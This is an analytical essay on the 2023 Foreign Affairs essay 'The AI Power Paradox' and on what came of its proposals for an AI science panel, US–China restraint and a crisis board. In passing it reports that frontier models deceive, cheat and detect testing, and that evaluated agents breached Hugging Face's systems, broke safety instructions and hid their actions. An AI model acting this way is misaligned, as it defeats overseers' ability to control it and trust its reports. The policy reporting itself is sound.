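# Bremmer and Suleyman's "The AI Power Paradox" (2023) and what became of its proposals and predictions

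## What did Bremmer and Suleyman argue and propose in 2023?

*The AI Power Paradox* (2023) is an essay by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman on governing artificial intelligence. Foreign Affairs, the journal of the Council on Foreign Relations, published it online on 16 August 2023 and in print in its September/October issue. Bremmer and Suleyman argued that AI was shifting power from states to technology companies faster than governments could write rules for it. They proposed three international regimes: a scientific panel like the one that assesses climate research, an arrangement between the United States and China to limit dangerous AI, and a body to handle AI crises, like the one that monitors global finance.

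AI had risen quickly up the agenda of world leaders. In *Can we govern AI before it's too late?*, Bremmer recalled that a year earlier no world leader he met had brought up AI, whereas now they all did. In May 2023 the G7 opened the "Hiroshima AI process", a forum for harmonising rules. The European Parliament passed its draft of the EU's AI Act in June. In July the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global watchdog, and seven leading developers pledged to follow voluntary safety guidelines.

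One of the seven was Inflection AI, where Suleyman was chief executive and a co-founder. The essay discloses this in a clause about the pledges. Suleyman had a direct interest because he was proposing rules for his own industry and a role for companies like his in making them. Bremmer had a milder interest as president and founder of Eurasia Group, a firm that advises companies on political risk and now, according to its *Geotechnology* page, on AI and multilateral governance too.

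### Why AI gets harder to govern

The paradox, Bremmer and Suleyman write, is that AI poses policy problems and evolves so fast that those problems become progressively harder to solve. The AI Act, the most ambitious law then in preparation, would apply in full only from 2026, by which time they expected models to have "advanced beyond recognition". As evidence of this speed, they point out that the computing power used to train the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for ten years, compared with a doubling every two years under Moore's Law, the old rule of thumb for chips.

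Regulators might cope with AI's speed alone, but AI is also software, which costs almost nothing to copy. Three years after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, open-source teams had matched it with free models less than one-sixtieth the size. Meta's Llama-1 leaked within days of its debut. AI is also general-purpose, so nearly all of it has both civilian and military uses. A system that drives cars can drive tanks, and one that diagnoses diseases might help someone create a new disease. A single dangerous "breakout" model released anywhere therefore becomes a problem everywhere, so rules in some countries do little good unless the others have them too.

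Bremmer and Suleyman also argue that, outside China, a handful of companies decide what AI models can do and who may use them, and that only these companies understand most of what they are building. These firms may keep their lead, or cheap copying may spread the technology to many smaller players. "Either way," they write, "the AI revolution will take place outside government." A regulator would have a few players to oversee in the first case and perhaps thousands in the second, and much of what they propose is meant to prepare for both.

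Bremmer and Suleyman argued that the two most influential governments, the United States and China, had little wish to slow AI development. Both saw a zero-sum race, and each feared the other's lead more than any risk from the technology, so either would see a pause as "foolish unilateral disarmament".

Bremmer and Suleyman therefore conclude that two familiar approaches will fail. Rules that political leaders make among themselves leave out the companies that control the technology. Treaties modeled on nuclear arms control suit weapons that are hard to build, hard to steal and controlled by governments, but AI has none of these traits. Export controls on advanced chips can slow the training of a model, but a trained model needs far fewer chips to run, so the controls do little to stop it from spreading.

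### From "technopolar" to "technoprudential"

Bremmer had made the claim about corporate power two years earlier. In October 2021, *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order* (Bremmer, 2021) introduced the word "technopolar" to accompany his Foreign Affairs essay "The Technopolar Moment". The word describes a world in which technology companies hold power of a kind once reserved for states. His main example was the aftermath of the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Without instruction from the state, Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google banished Parler, a social network that the rioters had used. His summary of the essay, *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, added that Microsoft, not the National Security Agency, had first discovered the Russian hackers inside US government systems.

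That earlier argument included the large caveat that governments still have power over technology companies, because servers, data centres, money and staff all sit on some state's territory and under its laws. Bremmer doubted that states would "go gently into the good night", and he later recalled that in one of three futures he sketched in 2021, states reasserted control over a fragmented cyberspace. The caveat is smaller in the 2023 essay with Suleyman, which grants that China may keep control of its companies and that Europe has managed, slowly, to regulate digital platforms, but treats AI as moving too fast for regulators to do the same again. Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023), a briefing from the same month, drew the practical conclusion that effective regulation would require giving major technology firms a formal role in making the rules.

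Bremmer and Suleyman modeled those rules on macroprudential policy, the part of financial regulation that protects the stability of the whole system rather than the health of any one bank. Their equivalent for AI, "technoprudentialism", means identifying and limiting the risks that AI poses to global stability without choking off innovation. The model is attractive because rivals already cooperate on financial stability. GZERO Media, Bremmer's own media company, says in *Can the world learn how to govern artificial intelligence before it’s too late?* that the United States, China and Europe work together on finance because it is too important to let it break. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) even places such governance "above" geopolitics.

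A commentary in Fortune (2026) made the same comparison three years later. It argued that finance, rather than nuclear arms control, is the right analogy for AI because no company or state can risk holding back alone.

The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in April 2009 in response to the financial crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 countries and four other financial centres, along with international bodies that set standards. Members look for vulnerabilities in the financial system, agree on policies to address them, and then monitor whether each country has carried the policies out. The FSB is not based on a treaty, and its policies are not legally binding. Members act by consensus and promise to implement at home what they have agreed.

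They often do so late. The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), led by former FSB chair Randal Quarles, found much progress but also "a concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation". Basel III, the package of bank rules that followed the crisis, was still incomplete after nearly two decades. A second report, published on 14 October 2026, traced the obstacles partly to national legal systems and partly to the way the FSB draws up its recommendations, according to *FSB、G20金融改革の実施停滞を検証 勧告の策定手順や文書標準化など6分野で改善提言* (2026), an article on the financial news site FinWave Japan. This is slow for a body meant to inspire the governance of AI, which changes by the month. The G20 created the FSB after a crash had shown every member how much damage financial contagion can do, whereas Bremmer and Suleyman wanted its AI counterpart in place before any comparable disaster.

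### Five principles

Bremmer and Suleyman want agreement on five principles before anyone drafts rules. Governance should be precautionary, agile, inclusive, impermeable and targeted. These terms are loose, but Bremmer and Suleyman use most of them to make a fairly specific demand.

Precaution would require developers to show that a system is safe above some reasonable threshold. Agility would let regulators revise rules as the technology changes. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) restated the case that December in *Building Blocks for AI Governance*, in the IMF's magazine, warning that a rule passed today might be irrelevant within months. Inclusion, the most unusual of the five, would have companies take part in international summits and sign any agreements on AI, though without the full rights of states. Scientists, trade unions and civil society groups would have seats too.

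Bremmer and Suleyman want governance to be impermeable because they worry about a breakout model. Partial participation still helps in climate policy because every country's cuts add to the total, but in AI, they argue, the worst-governed country or company sets the level of safety for everyone. The regime would therefore have to cover the whole globe and the whole supply chain, from chip production to the final user, and be easy to join and hard to leave. Finally, targeting means using different tools for different harms, such as controls on data collection or chip sales, or in some cases only voluntary guidance. To choose among these tools, regulators would need a working catalogue of AI's effects and direct access to the most important models to audit them.

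### Three regimes

The first regime is a scientific body modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. It would regularly evaluate the state of AI, assess risks impartially, forecast scenarios and consider technical policy solutions. Bremmer and Suleyman require it to have a "global imprimatur" and to be scientifically and geopolitically independent. Its reports would inform international negotiations. Bremmer and Suleyman do not specify who should convene the body, but Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) names the United Nations.

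The second regime would keep the AI race between the United States and China in check and stop the spread of systems powerful enough to threaten the authority of states. Bremmer and Suleyman think this is the one danger both governments might want to contain together. A third party, which they do not name, would propose and police the guardrails, and inspectors would apply arms control methods to advanced chips and data centres. Eurasia Group's version also includes the two countries' largest technology companies in the arrangement. The journalist Robert Wright, in Nonzero's *AI enlightenment is dawning*, welcomed the essay for coming closer than anything else he had seen to suggesting such an arrangement to the two countries.

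It is odd that Bremmer and Suleyman draw on arms control a few pages after calling the nuclear comparison out of date. The two passages are consistent if verification applies only to hardware, which, unlike software, is bulky and countable. But they also say that hardware controls do little once someone has trained a model. In their December article they went further and wrote that monitoring AI would be harder than monitoring nuclear weapons had been thirty years earlier. So the second regime can at best slow the arrival of dangerous systems, and the third has to deal with any that arrive anyway.

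That third regime is the Geotechnology Stability Board. Like the FSB, it would be a technocratic body that looks for weaknesses and coordinates national authorities, but its job would be to prevent or respond to AI crises. It would communicate directly with the big AI companies, which Bremmer and Suleyman liken to systemically important banks. It would also be responsible for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous one, the board would need "clear authority" to take it down or direct national authorities to do so.

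The proposal differs from its model, the FSB, which cannot issue binding orders and has no commercial banks as members. A board that could compel a government to remove a file from servers on its territory would need something much closer to a treaty, but Bremmer and Suleyman say only that its authority would be "rooted in government support". Removing the original upload would also leave existing copies untouched, and their argument began with how easy copying is. They mention "interventionist cybertools" that Washington and Beijing might use together against proliferation, but do not explain what these would be.

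### Where the design strains

Bremmer and Suleyman want governance with no gaps, but they concede near the end that political will is lacking and that "all incentives point toward continued inaction". They answer that a well-designed regime would suit every party, since uncontained AI would be bad for business and against every country's interest. That may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with their own account of Washington and Beijing, who fear each other more than they fear the technology. Getting both sides to act on an interest they share is the problem the essay set out to solve. Making the regime easy to join and hard to leave does not help much either, because the difficulty of leaving does not affect a country that never joins. The claim that one weak link is enough to undo the whole system, which would make a partial version worth little, looks too strong. A regime that covered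 only the few companies able to train frontier models, the most capable of their time, would surely reduce some risks but not others.

Bremmer and Suleyman acknowledge that giving companies a seat in AI governance risks regulatory capture, where an industry bends its regulator to its own ends. They reply that states should "always retain final veto power over policy decisions" and that some matters should stay with governments alone. The veto gives governments the last word but does less to prevent capture, because companies can still shape what governments believe and want, and Bremmer and Suleyman have already said that governments "neither understand nor control AI". Their demand that regulators get direct access to models and hire people able to examine them offers better protection, because a government that can check a company's claims is harder to sway. A veto over policy also does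 not give governments the power to stop a company's work. One World Trust's response to the essay, *Beyond the Paradox*, argued that in the coming years governments would need the ability to halt AI development as well as steer it.

### The letter from Marc Rotenberg

The sharpest published objection came from Marc Rotenberg, founder and executive director of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, in a letter in the November/December 2023 issue of Foreign Affairs. Bremmer and Suleyman had written that policymakers had "begun to wake up" to AI, citing the Hiroshima process of May 2023 as their first example. Rotenberg replied that governments had been working on AI for years. Japan had led an international effort since the 2016 G7 summit. The OECD adopted AI principles in 2019, the G20 issued guidelines the same year, and UNESCO adopted a recommendation on ethics in 2021. A Council of Europe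 treaty was in preparation. Rotenberg wrote that by ignoring this work, Bremmer and Suleyman made the problems of AI governance "appear more intractable than they are" and would return everyone to where they were in 2015.

Rotenberg was wrong to include the EU's AI Act in his list of neglected work, since the essay discusses it twice. He was right about the rest, and the omission matters because Bremmer and Suleyman call for "starting from scratch". They could have replied that the older texts were mostly statements of principle and that none of them governed the companies building the most powerful models. No such reply appeared with the letter, although the same pages carry Stephen Biddle's answer to a critic of his article on Ukraine. Bremmer and Suleyman did not address the objection in their December article for the IMF either, where they wrote again that governments "woke up to this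 challenge" in 2023.

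## Did the world get a scientific panel on AI like the one on climate?

Rotenberg's complaint that the essay passed over years of earlier work fits its first proposal well. Bremmer and Suleyman do not mention the Global Partnership on AI, which began as an attempt by Canada and France to build an IPCC for AI. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and President Emmanuel Macron announced the plan in June 2018, and that December Trudeau published a very broad mandate for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The panel would write reports whenever its members asked for them, on matters from economic change to cultural diversity, and would also guide the "responsible adoption" of AI. A little over a year later, according to WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*, the founders had renamed it the Global Partnership on AI, and the United States was the only G7 country that had not joined.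 The United States joined in May 2020, largely to counter China, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *US Joins International AI Panel*. By 2024 the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had absorbed the partnership.

Suleyman returned to the idea in October 2023, two weeks before the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England. He and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued for a panel in the Financial Times article *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023). They wrote that politicians did not yet know what they would be regulating. A panel could tell them which models existed, what each could do, who was using them and where the technology might be in three years. Computer scientists, not diplomats, would run it. It would not do its own research or propose policy, which Suleyman and Schmidt thought would keep it free of conflicts of interest.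 They hoped companies would report to it even before any law required them to.

Eight days later the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a fuller outline by Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. The seven authors also included Bremmer, Schmidt and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The body proposed in the essay would have covered everything from the definition of AI to possible policies, but IPAIS would deal only with safety and security. It would start as "a purely fact-finding exercise" and avoid acquiring any regulatory or policymaking authority.

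The panel would also protect corporate intellectual property, so that companies would be comfortable sharing details. Suleyman and Amodei both ran AI companies, so this principle suited them. Still, a panel without legal powers can learn about unreleased models only from firms that are willing to share information. The outline left open who would pay for the panel and how to win it broad international support.

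### The report that came out of Bletchley

Something close to IPAIS appeared almost at once. At Bletchley the UK government, with support from 28 countries and the EU, commissioned a report on the risks of advanced AI from a team under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report in early 2025 and the next in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with full discretion over its content. Governments and international organisations nominated an advisory panel but did not approve the text. Bengio told the news site Transformer, in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that a number of the concerns in the report had been "only theoretical until this year", when frontier models showed early signs of deception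 and cheating.

The report does most of what IPAIS was meant to do, but it is unclear whether the IPAIS proposal influenced it. Carnegie published the outline five days before the summit opened, which left very little time to influence the summit, and the comparison with the IPCC had already been circulating for five years.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), which came out of a workshop held by Carnegie and Oxford, describes the interim version as the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of these risks, but also lists its limits. The UK alone had set the procedures, and only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich. The report's writers used published sources and had no way to bring in proprietary data. The report covered only risks, though many governments care at least as much about benefits.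 Ireland's representative put on record a concern that the tone was "excessively negative".

### The route through the United Nations

The UN's version took longer. In October 2023 Secretary-General Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI, an idea that dated from 2020, with 39 members and a year to report. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists Bremmer, and *The UN unveils plan for AI*, published by his own outlet, GZERO Media, discloses that he served as a rapporteur. Suleyman was not a member, but the industry was well represented. James Manyika of Google co-chaired the body, and executives from Microsoft and OpenAI sat on it.

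The advisory body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), made seven recommendations, the first of which was to create an international scientific panel. The same month, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy in which they committed to creating the panel. Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel "the direct product" of the advisory body's recommendation.

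Bremmer therefore helped produce the document that led to the panel. He could have used that role to promote the essay's idea, but this does not show that the UN took the idea from the essay. He was one of 39 people involved, and anyone who had followed the climate talks could have thought of a scientific panel.

The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025, without a vote, in resolution 79/325. Under its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report every year and may add thematic briefs. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. An early draft left appointments to an independent committee. Negotiators replaced the committee with a closed list from the Secretary-General, according to CADE's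 *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

The resolution excludes military AI from the panel's work. That is a large gap if Bremmer and Suleyman are right that almost all AI has both civilian and military uses. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) asked how the panel would treat such technology, which the resolution does not specify.

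Guterres chose his 40 nominees from more than 2,600 candidates. The United States had let the resolution through six months earlier, but it asked for a recorded vote when the list came before the General Assembly in February 2026. The list passed by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because of the Russian member. Another 72 countries did not vote.

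The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. She added that Washington would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2026). China voted in favour and asked the panel to make capacity-building a core issue. Two American academics still sit on the panel, as do two Chinese experts. But Bremmer and Suleyman had wanted every major AI power to back such a panel, and the United States, the biggest, does not back this one.

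### What the panel has published

The members first met on 3 March 2026. Their co-chairs are Bengio, who still leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. On 1 July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report. Its main warning is that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Some models can also detect testing, which makes the results harder to trust. The panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Policymakers therefore face what it calls an evidence dilemma, in which waiting for clear evidence may leave them too late to act.

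The rest of the report is more about who gains and who loses. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025. 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Employment among young American workers in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by about 15% relative to others, but Danish data show almost no effect. The panel takes this contrast as evidence that institutions matter.

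Some of this comes from the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition the panel cites on the pace of progress and the reliance on developers' goodwill. Because Bengio leads both efforts, a government that distrusted one report would be unlikely to see the other as a fully independent check.

The preliminary report was written for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and delegates had it for less than a week beforehand. The same resolution created the Dialogue, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and civil society groups. It lasts two days at most, and its co-chairs write a non-binding summary. The co-chairs of the next one, in New York in May 2027, have the harder task of holding talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The AI panel's reports do not feed into any negotiations comparable to the climate treaty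 talks that the IPCC's reports inform.

The panel's first thematic brief was narrower and quicker to produce. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September the panel released its assessment, which it summarised in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). Researchers had long said that loss of control would require a goal the AI's makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. Bengio said that all three had now occurred together in a real system. The panel found that basic cybersecurity lapses were the default explanation. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that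 people can control more capable agents, but it did not predict a severe loss of control.

This is close to the "early-warning function" that Suleyman and Schmidt had asked for. To publish quickly, the panel released an unedited version of the brief.

| | The essay's panel | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Not specified | Governments choose the leadership, which selects the authors | UK commissioned the chair; governments and international bodies nominate advisers | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
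| Who approves the text | Not specified, but the panel is to be independent | Governments, line by line, for the summary | The chair and the expert writers | The panel itself |
| Length of cycle | "Regularly" | Five to seven years | One year | One year, plus briefs |
| Scope | State of AI, risks, impacts, scenarios and policy options | Climate science, impacts, adaptation and mitigation | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
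| Power to recommend policy | May consider technical policy solutions | Assesses options without prescribing any | None | None |
| Access to company data | Not specified for this body | Relies on published literature | No special access | No right of access |
| US and Chinese support | Needs both | Both took part in the last completed cycle | Both backed the 2023 launch | China for, United States against |

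### Speed against government approval

The IPCC is less independent of governments than Bremmer and Suleyman suggest. Its scientists work in thematic groups, on subjects such as the physical science or the effects of warming, and assess the peer-reviewed literature in very long reports. They also draft a summary for policymakers, which representatives of 195 governments must approve line by line. Pouget and colleagues say the whole process takes five to seven years. The current cycle will end only in 2029 or 2030, according to Geden (2025).

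Having governments approve the findings is slow and can soften them. Critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic to reach a compromise. But governments find it hard to disown conclusions whose wording they have accepted, and officials who spend years on the process learn the subject. This is a large part of why the IPCC has influence in negotiations.

An AI panel could not easily copy the IPCC. If one had started in August 2023 and followed the IPCC's schedule, its first report would have come out between 2028 and 2030. Bremmer and Suleyman's argument about the speed of AI therefore counts against their choice of the IPCC as a model, and they do not address the conflict.

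The UN chose speed and independence, so neither governments nor the UN itself reviews or approves the panel's findings. In this respect the panel most resembles the UN committee on the effects of atomic radiation, whose reports governments comment on but do not approve. Pouget and colleagues had considered that committee as a model but thought it would work less well for AI. Radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economics, while AI changes constantly and governments have a great deal of money and power at stake in it.

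The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a middle way: an advisory council that could amend and approve each report by a two-thirds majority, so that no single country could block it. The resolution includes no such council. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains part of the reason in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have some link to the panel and more say in nominating its members, but richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

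The decision not to require governments' approval was probably right, given how the United States voted in February. A requirement that every government agree to every line would have let the United States block the first report alone. But requiring approval by only two-thirds of governments would have prevented that and given the report some political backing, whereas now no government has endorsed its findings.

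### The objections

Oweke worries mainly about the panel's procedures. Member states wrote the rules for the IPCC and its counterpart on biodiversity, but they could not agree on detailed rules for the AI panel, so they passed a vague resolution and left the panel to write its own. Its forty members, who meet mostly online and mostly do not know the UN, must decide how to select evidence, review drafts and handle disagreement while also writing a report every year. Oweke grants that this leaves them unusually free to set up the panel well. At the February vote, the British representative suggested that the members agree on their procedures and publish them.

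He also points out that four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. Requiring members to disclose conflicts of interest and allowing no more than two per affiliation helps a little, but disclosing an interest does not remove it. Still, four is a small minority, and a panel without anyone from the industry would know less about how companies build and test frontier models. Bremmer and Suleyman would presumably have wanted more people from industry. Funding may be the bigger problem, since Chatham House reported that the UN office supporting the panel would apparently depend on voluntary contributions, including from technology firms.

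Another complaint is about how the panel defines AI, a question Bremmer and Suleyman had wanted their scientific body to settle. The panel describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that this definition doesn't mention the people who make these systems. The OECD's 2019 definition mentioned "human-defined objectives", and the EU's AI Act still refers to systems that someone has designed. Salvaggio fears that policies based on the panel's wording will obscure who is responsible, and thinks the wording reflects Bengio's concern with AI that escapes its designers' intentions.

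The criticism is fair to the definition, but the rest of the report is better. The panel writes that decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", and Salvaggio quotes its finding that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. The OECD had also dropped "human-defined" by 2023, well before the panel existed. But lawmakers are more likely to copy a definition than a whole report, so the panel would do well to put developers back in the definition.

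The most basic objection came in 2024, before the panel existed, when Pouget and colleagues argued that no single body could do the whole job. Covering many topics wins support from more countries but slows the work and gives them more to disagree about. Relying on peer-reviewed research is rigorous but leaves out what AI companies know. They therefore recommended two reports. The UN and governments would write a broad one over several years, and independent scientists would write a yearly one on advanced AI.

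There are now two reports, both yearly and controlled by scientists. Nobody is writing the slow report that governments would approve. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led report under the UN might dilute the discussion of AI's risks and still fail to win political legitimacy. The September brief suggests that dilution has not been a problem so far. The American vote gives more reason to worry about legitimacy, but the United States objected to the UN handling AI at all, so a government-approved report might have fared no better.

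Neither report has solved the problem of getting data from companies. Pouget and colleagues suggested that trusted intermediaries collect confidential information from developers and pass it on in anonymised form. The resolution includes no such arrangement for the UN panel, whose members can ask companies for information but cannot require it. The General Assembly can revisit these terms, or end the panel, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in its 2027–28 session.

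## How far have summits, safety institutes and US–China talks filled the other two roles?

A scientific panel only has to inform governments. The other two regimes that Bremmer and Suleyman proposed, one to restrain the race between the United States and China and one to handle emergencies, would require governments and companies to accept obligations and let outsiders check their compliance. Four AI summits, a group of government testing institutes and limited diplomacy between the two countries have each filled part of these roles. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the first summit in June 2023, two months before the essay appeared, so the essay did not prompt the summits.

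### The summits

Twenty-eight countries and the EU met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 and signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China both signed, which did not happen again until 2026. The declaration created no legal duties, and companies attended but did not sign it. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and leading developers, which included Suleyman's Inflection AI but not China, backed a plan for governments to test new models before and after release.

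Companies made more specific promises in Seoul in May 2024, when sixteen developers from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. A few more joined later. Each promised to publish, before the next summit, the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. One signatory, Zhipu AI, is Chinese, although the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement at the same summit.

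This is the closest the summits have come to the essay's demand that companies sign agreements on AI. But only companies signed the document, there is no penalty for breaking it, and each company sets its own threshold. Several had published nothing by the deadline, the Paris summit in February 2025.

In Paris, about sixty countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and the United Kingdom declined, for almost opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the meeting that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal seriously enough with national security.

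The United States again signed the summit declaration in New Delhi in February 2026, along with China, Britain and more than eighty other countries and organisations. The declaration is entirely voluntary and mostly concerns access to AI and its economic benefits. American and Indian developers separately promised to share data on how people use their models and to test them in more languages. The American government still opposed international rules. Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

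Over the four summits, governments agreed most easily when they asked least of one another. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted strict, universal rules, but none of the summit texts is binding. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, which opened for signature in September 2024, does bind the countries that ratify it, and the United States, Britain and the EU all signed. It came out of the older work that Rotenberg had accused the essay of ignoring. The treaty would still not satisfy Bremmer and Suleyman, because companies cannot join it, each country may choose how to apply it to the private sector, and it exempts national security.

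### The safety institutes

Bremmer and Suleyman wanted regulators to have an audit system that could "directly access core technologies". The British and American governments announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. The institutes' staff test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and try to break developers' safeguards.

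Both governments narrowed the work in 2025. In February Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute, gave it more to do on crime and national security, and removed bias and freedom of speech from its remit. In June the US Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department made it the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing and told it to assess foreign AI systems and guard against "burdensome" regulation by other countries. That last task makes CAISI unlikely to become part of a global regulator.

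The testers seem to be good. In 2025 CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's tool for carrying out tasks on a user's behalf. An attack using them succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's own account. Starting that May, the British institute tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse every week, using tools the public does not have.

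That is the kind of direct access the essay asked for, but the company decides whether to grant it. The American institute's first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, were voluntary, and CAISI worked on the same basis until the government's 2026 order on model review. In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was still "offering" companies the institute's help with independent evaluation in November 2026. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government wants an international agreement before it brings in a dedicated AI law. Voluntary access works well while a company wants the help, but it is less useful when a company is in a hurry or has something to hide, and those are the cases auditors are meant to handle.

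Since 2 August 2026, EU law has allowed the European Commission's AI Office to demand documents from developers of the most capable models, evaluate those models and request access to them, which can include source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Next Web reported that the unit responsible had 36 people at the time. Bremmer and Suleyman had warned that an audit system would need "the right talent", and 36 people is not many to examine models from every large developer in the world. Even so, the AI Office is much closer to the auditor they proposed than anything the summits produced.

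The institutes also work together through an international network, which ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, launched in San Francisco in November 2024. The members, which do not include China, compare testing methods and run joint exercises. In the first exercise they tested Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had already published, so they did not need privileged access to it. In December 2025 they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The new name fits, since members agree on how to measure models and leave each government to decide what to do about the results.

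### Washington and Beijing

The essay's second regime depended most on China, and at first the US and Chinese governments talked. President Biden and President Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to open a dialogue on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The meeting produced no joint statement and led to no agreement. In Lima that November, the two presidents affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

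The Lima statement matters because a mistake with nuclear weapons could kill millions of people, and because China had until then been reluctant to discuss them with the United States in almost any form. But it is only a sentence that the two leaders agreed on, with no way to verify that either country complies. It also covers only what the two militaries do with AI, not the race to build powerful systems or the spread of those systems.

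American controls on chip exports do address the AI race between the United States and China. They began in October 2022, before the essay was published, and restrict the hardware that Bremmer and Suleyman wanted to monitor. But Bremmer and Suleyman wanted a third party to police both countries, whereas the United States writes the export rules alone, to hold China back, and can change them whenever it likes. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Controls that the United States can lift for a share of the sales give China no reason to accept limits of its own.

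Bremmer himself is pessimistic about the US and China. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, he said there was "literally zero trust" between the two countries on AI (clip described in GZERO Media's *Ian Bremmer*, 2026). In September, after President Trump's spring visit to Beijing, Bremmer still thought they were heading for confrontation (GZERO Media, *The world isn't governing AI fast enough*, 2026). Guterres told him that month that an unchecked race between the two countries would end in catastrophe for all of humankind (GZERO Media, *AI is moving too fast for the world to keep up*, 2026).

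The US and China both appear to worry about losing control of AI. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, ran an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. This is compatible with what Bremmer said, since two governments can share that fear and still not believe each other's promises. "The AI Power Paradox" predicted that the threat of uncontrolled AI would give them "strong incentives to coordinate", but it did not say who would check that each kept its side of a bargain.

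Britain has volunteered for at least part of that job. In September Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that Burnham was presenting the country as an honest broker. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 will agree while Britain holds its presidency in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

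- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The British institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

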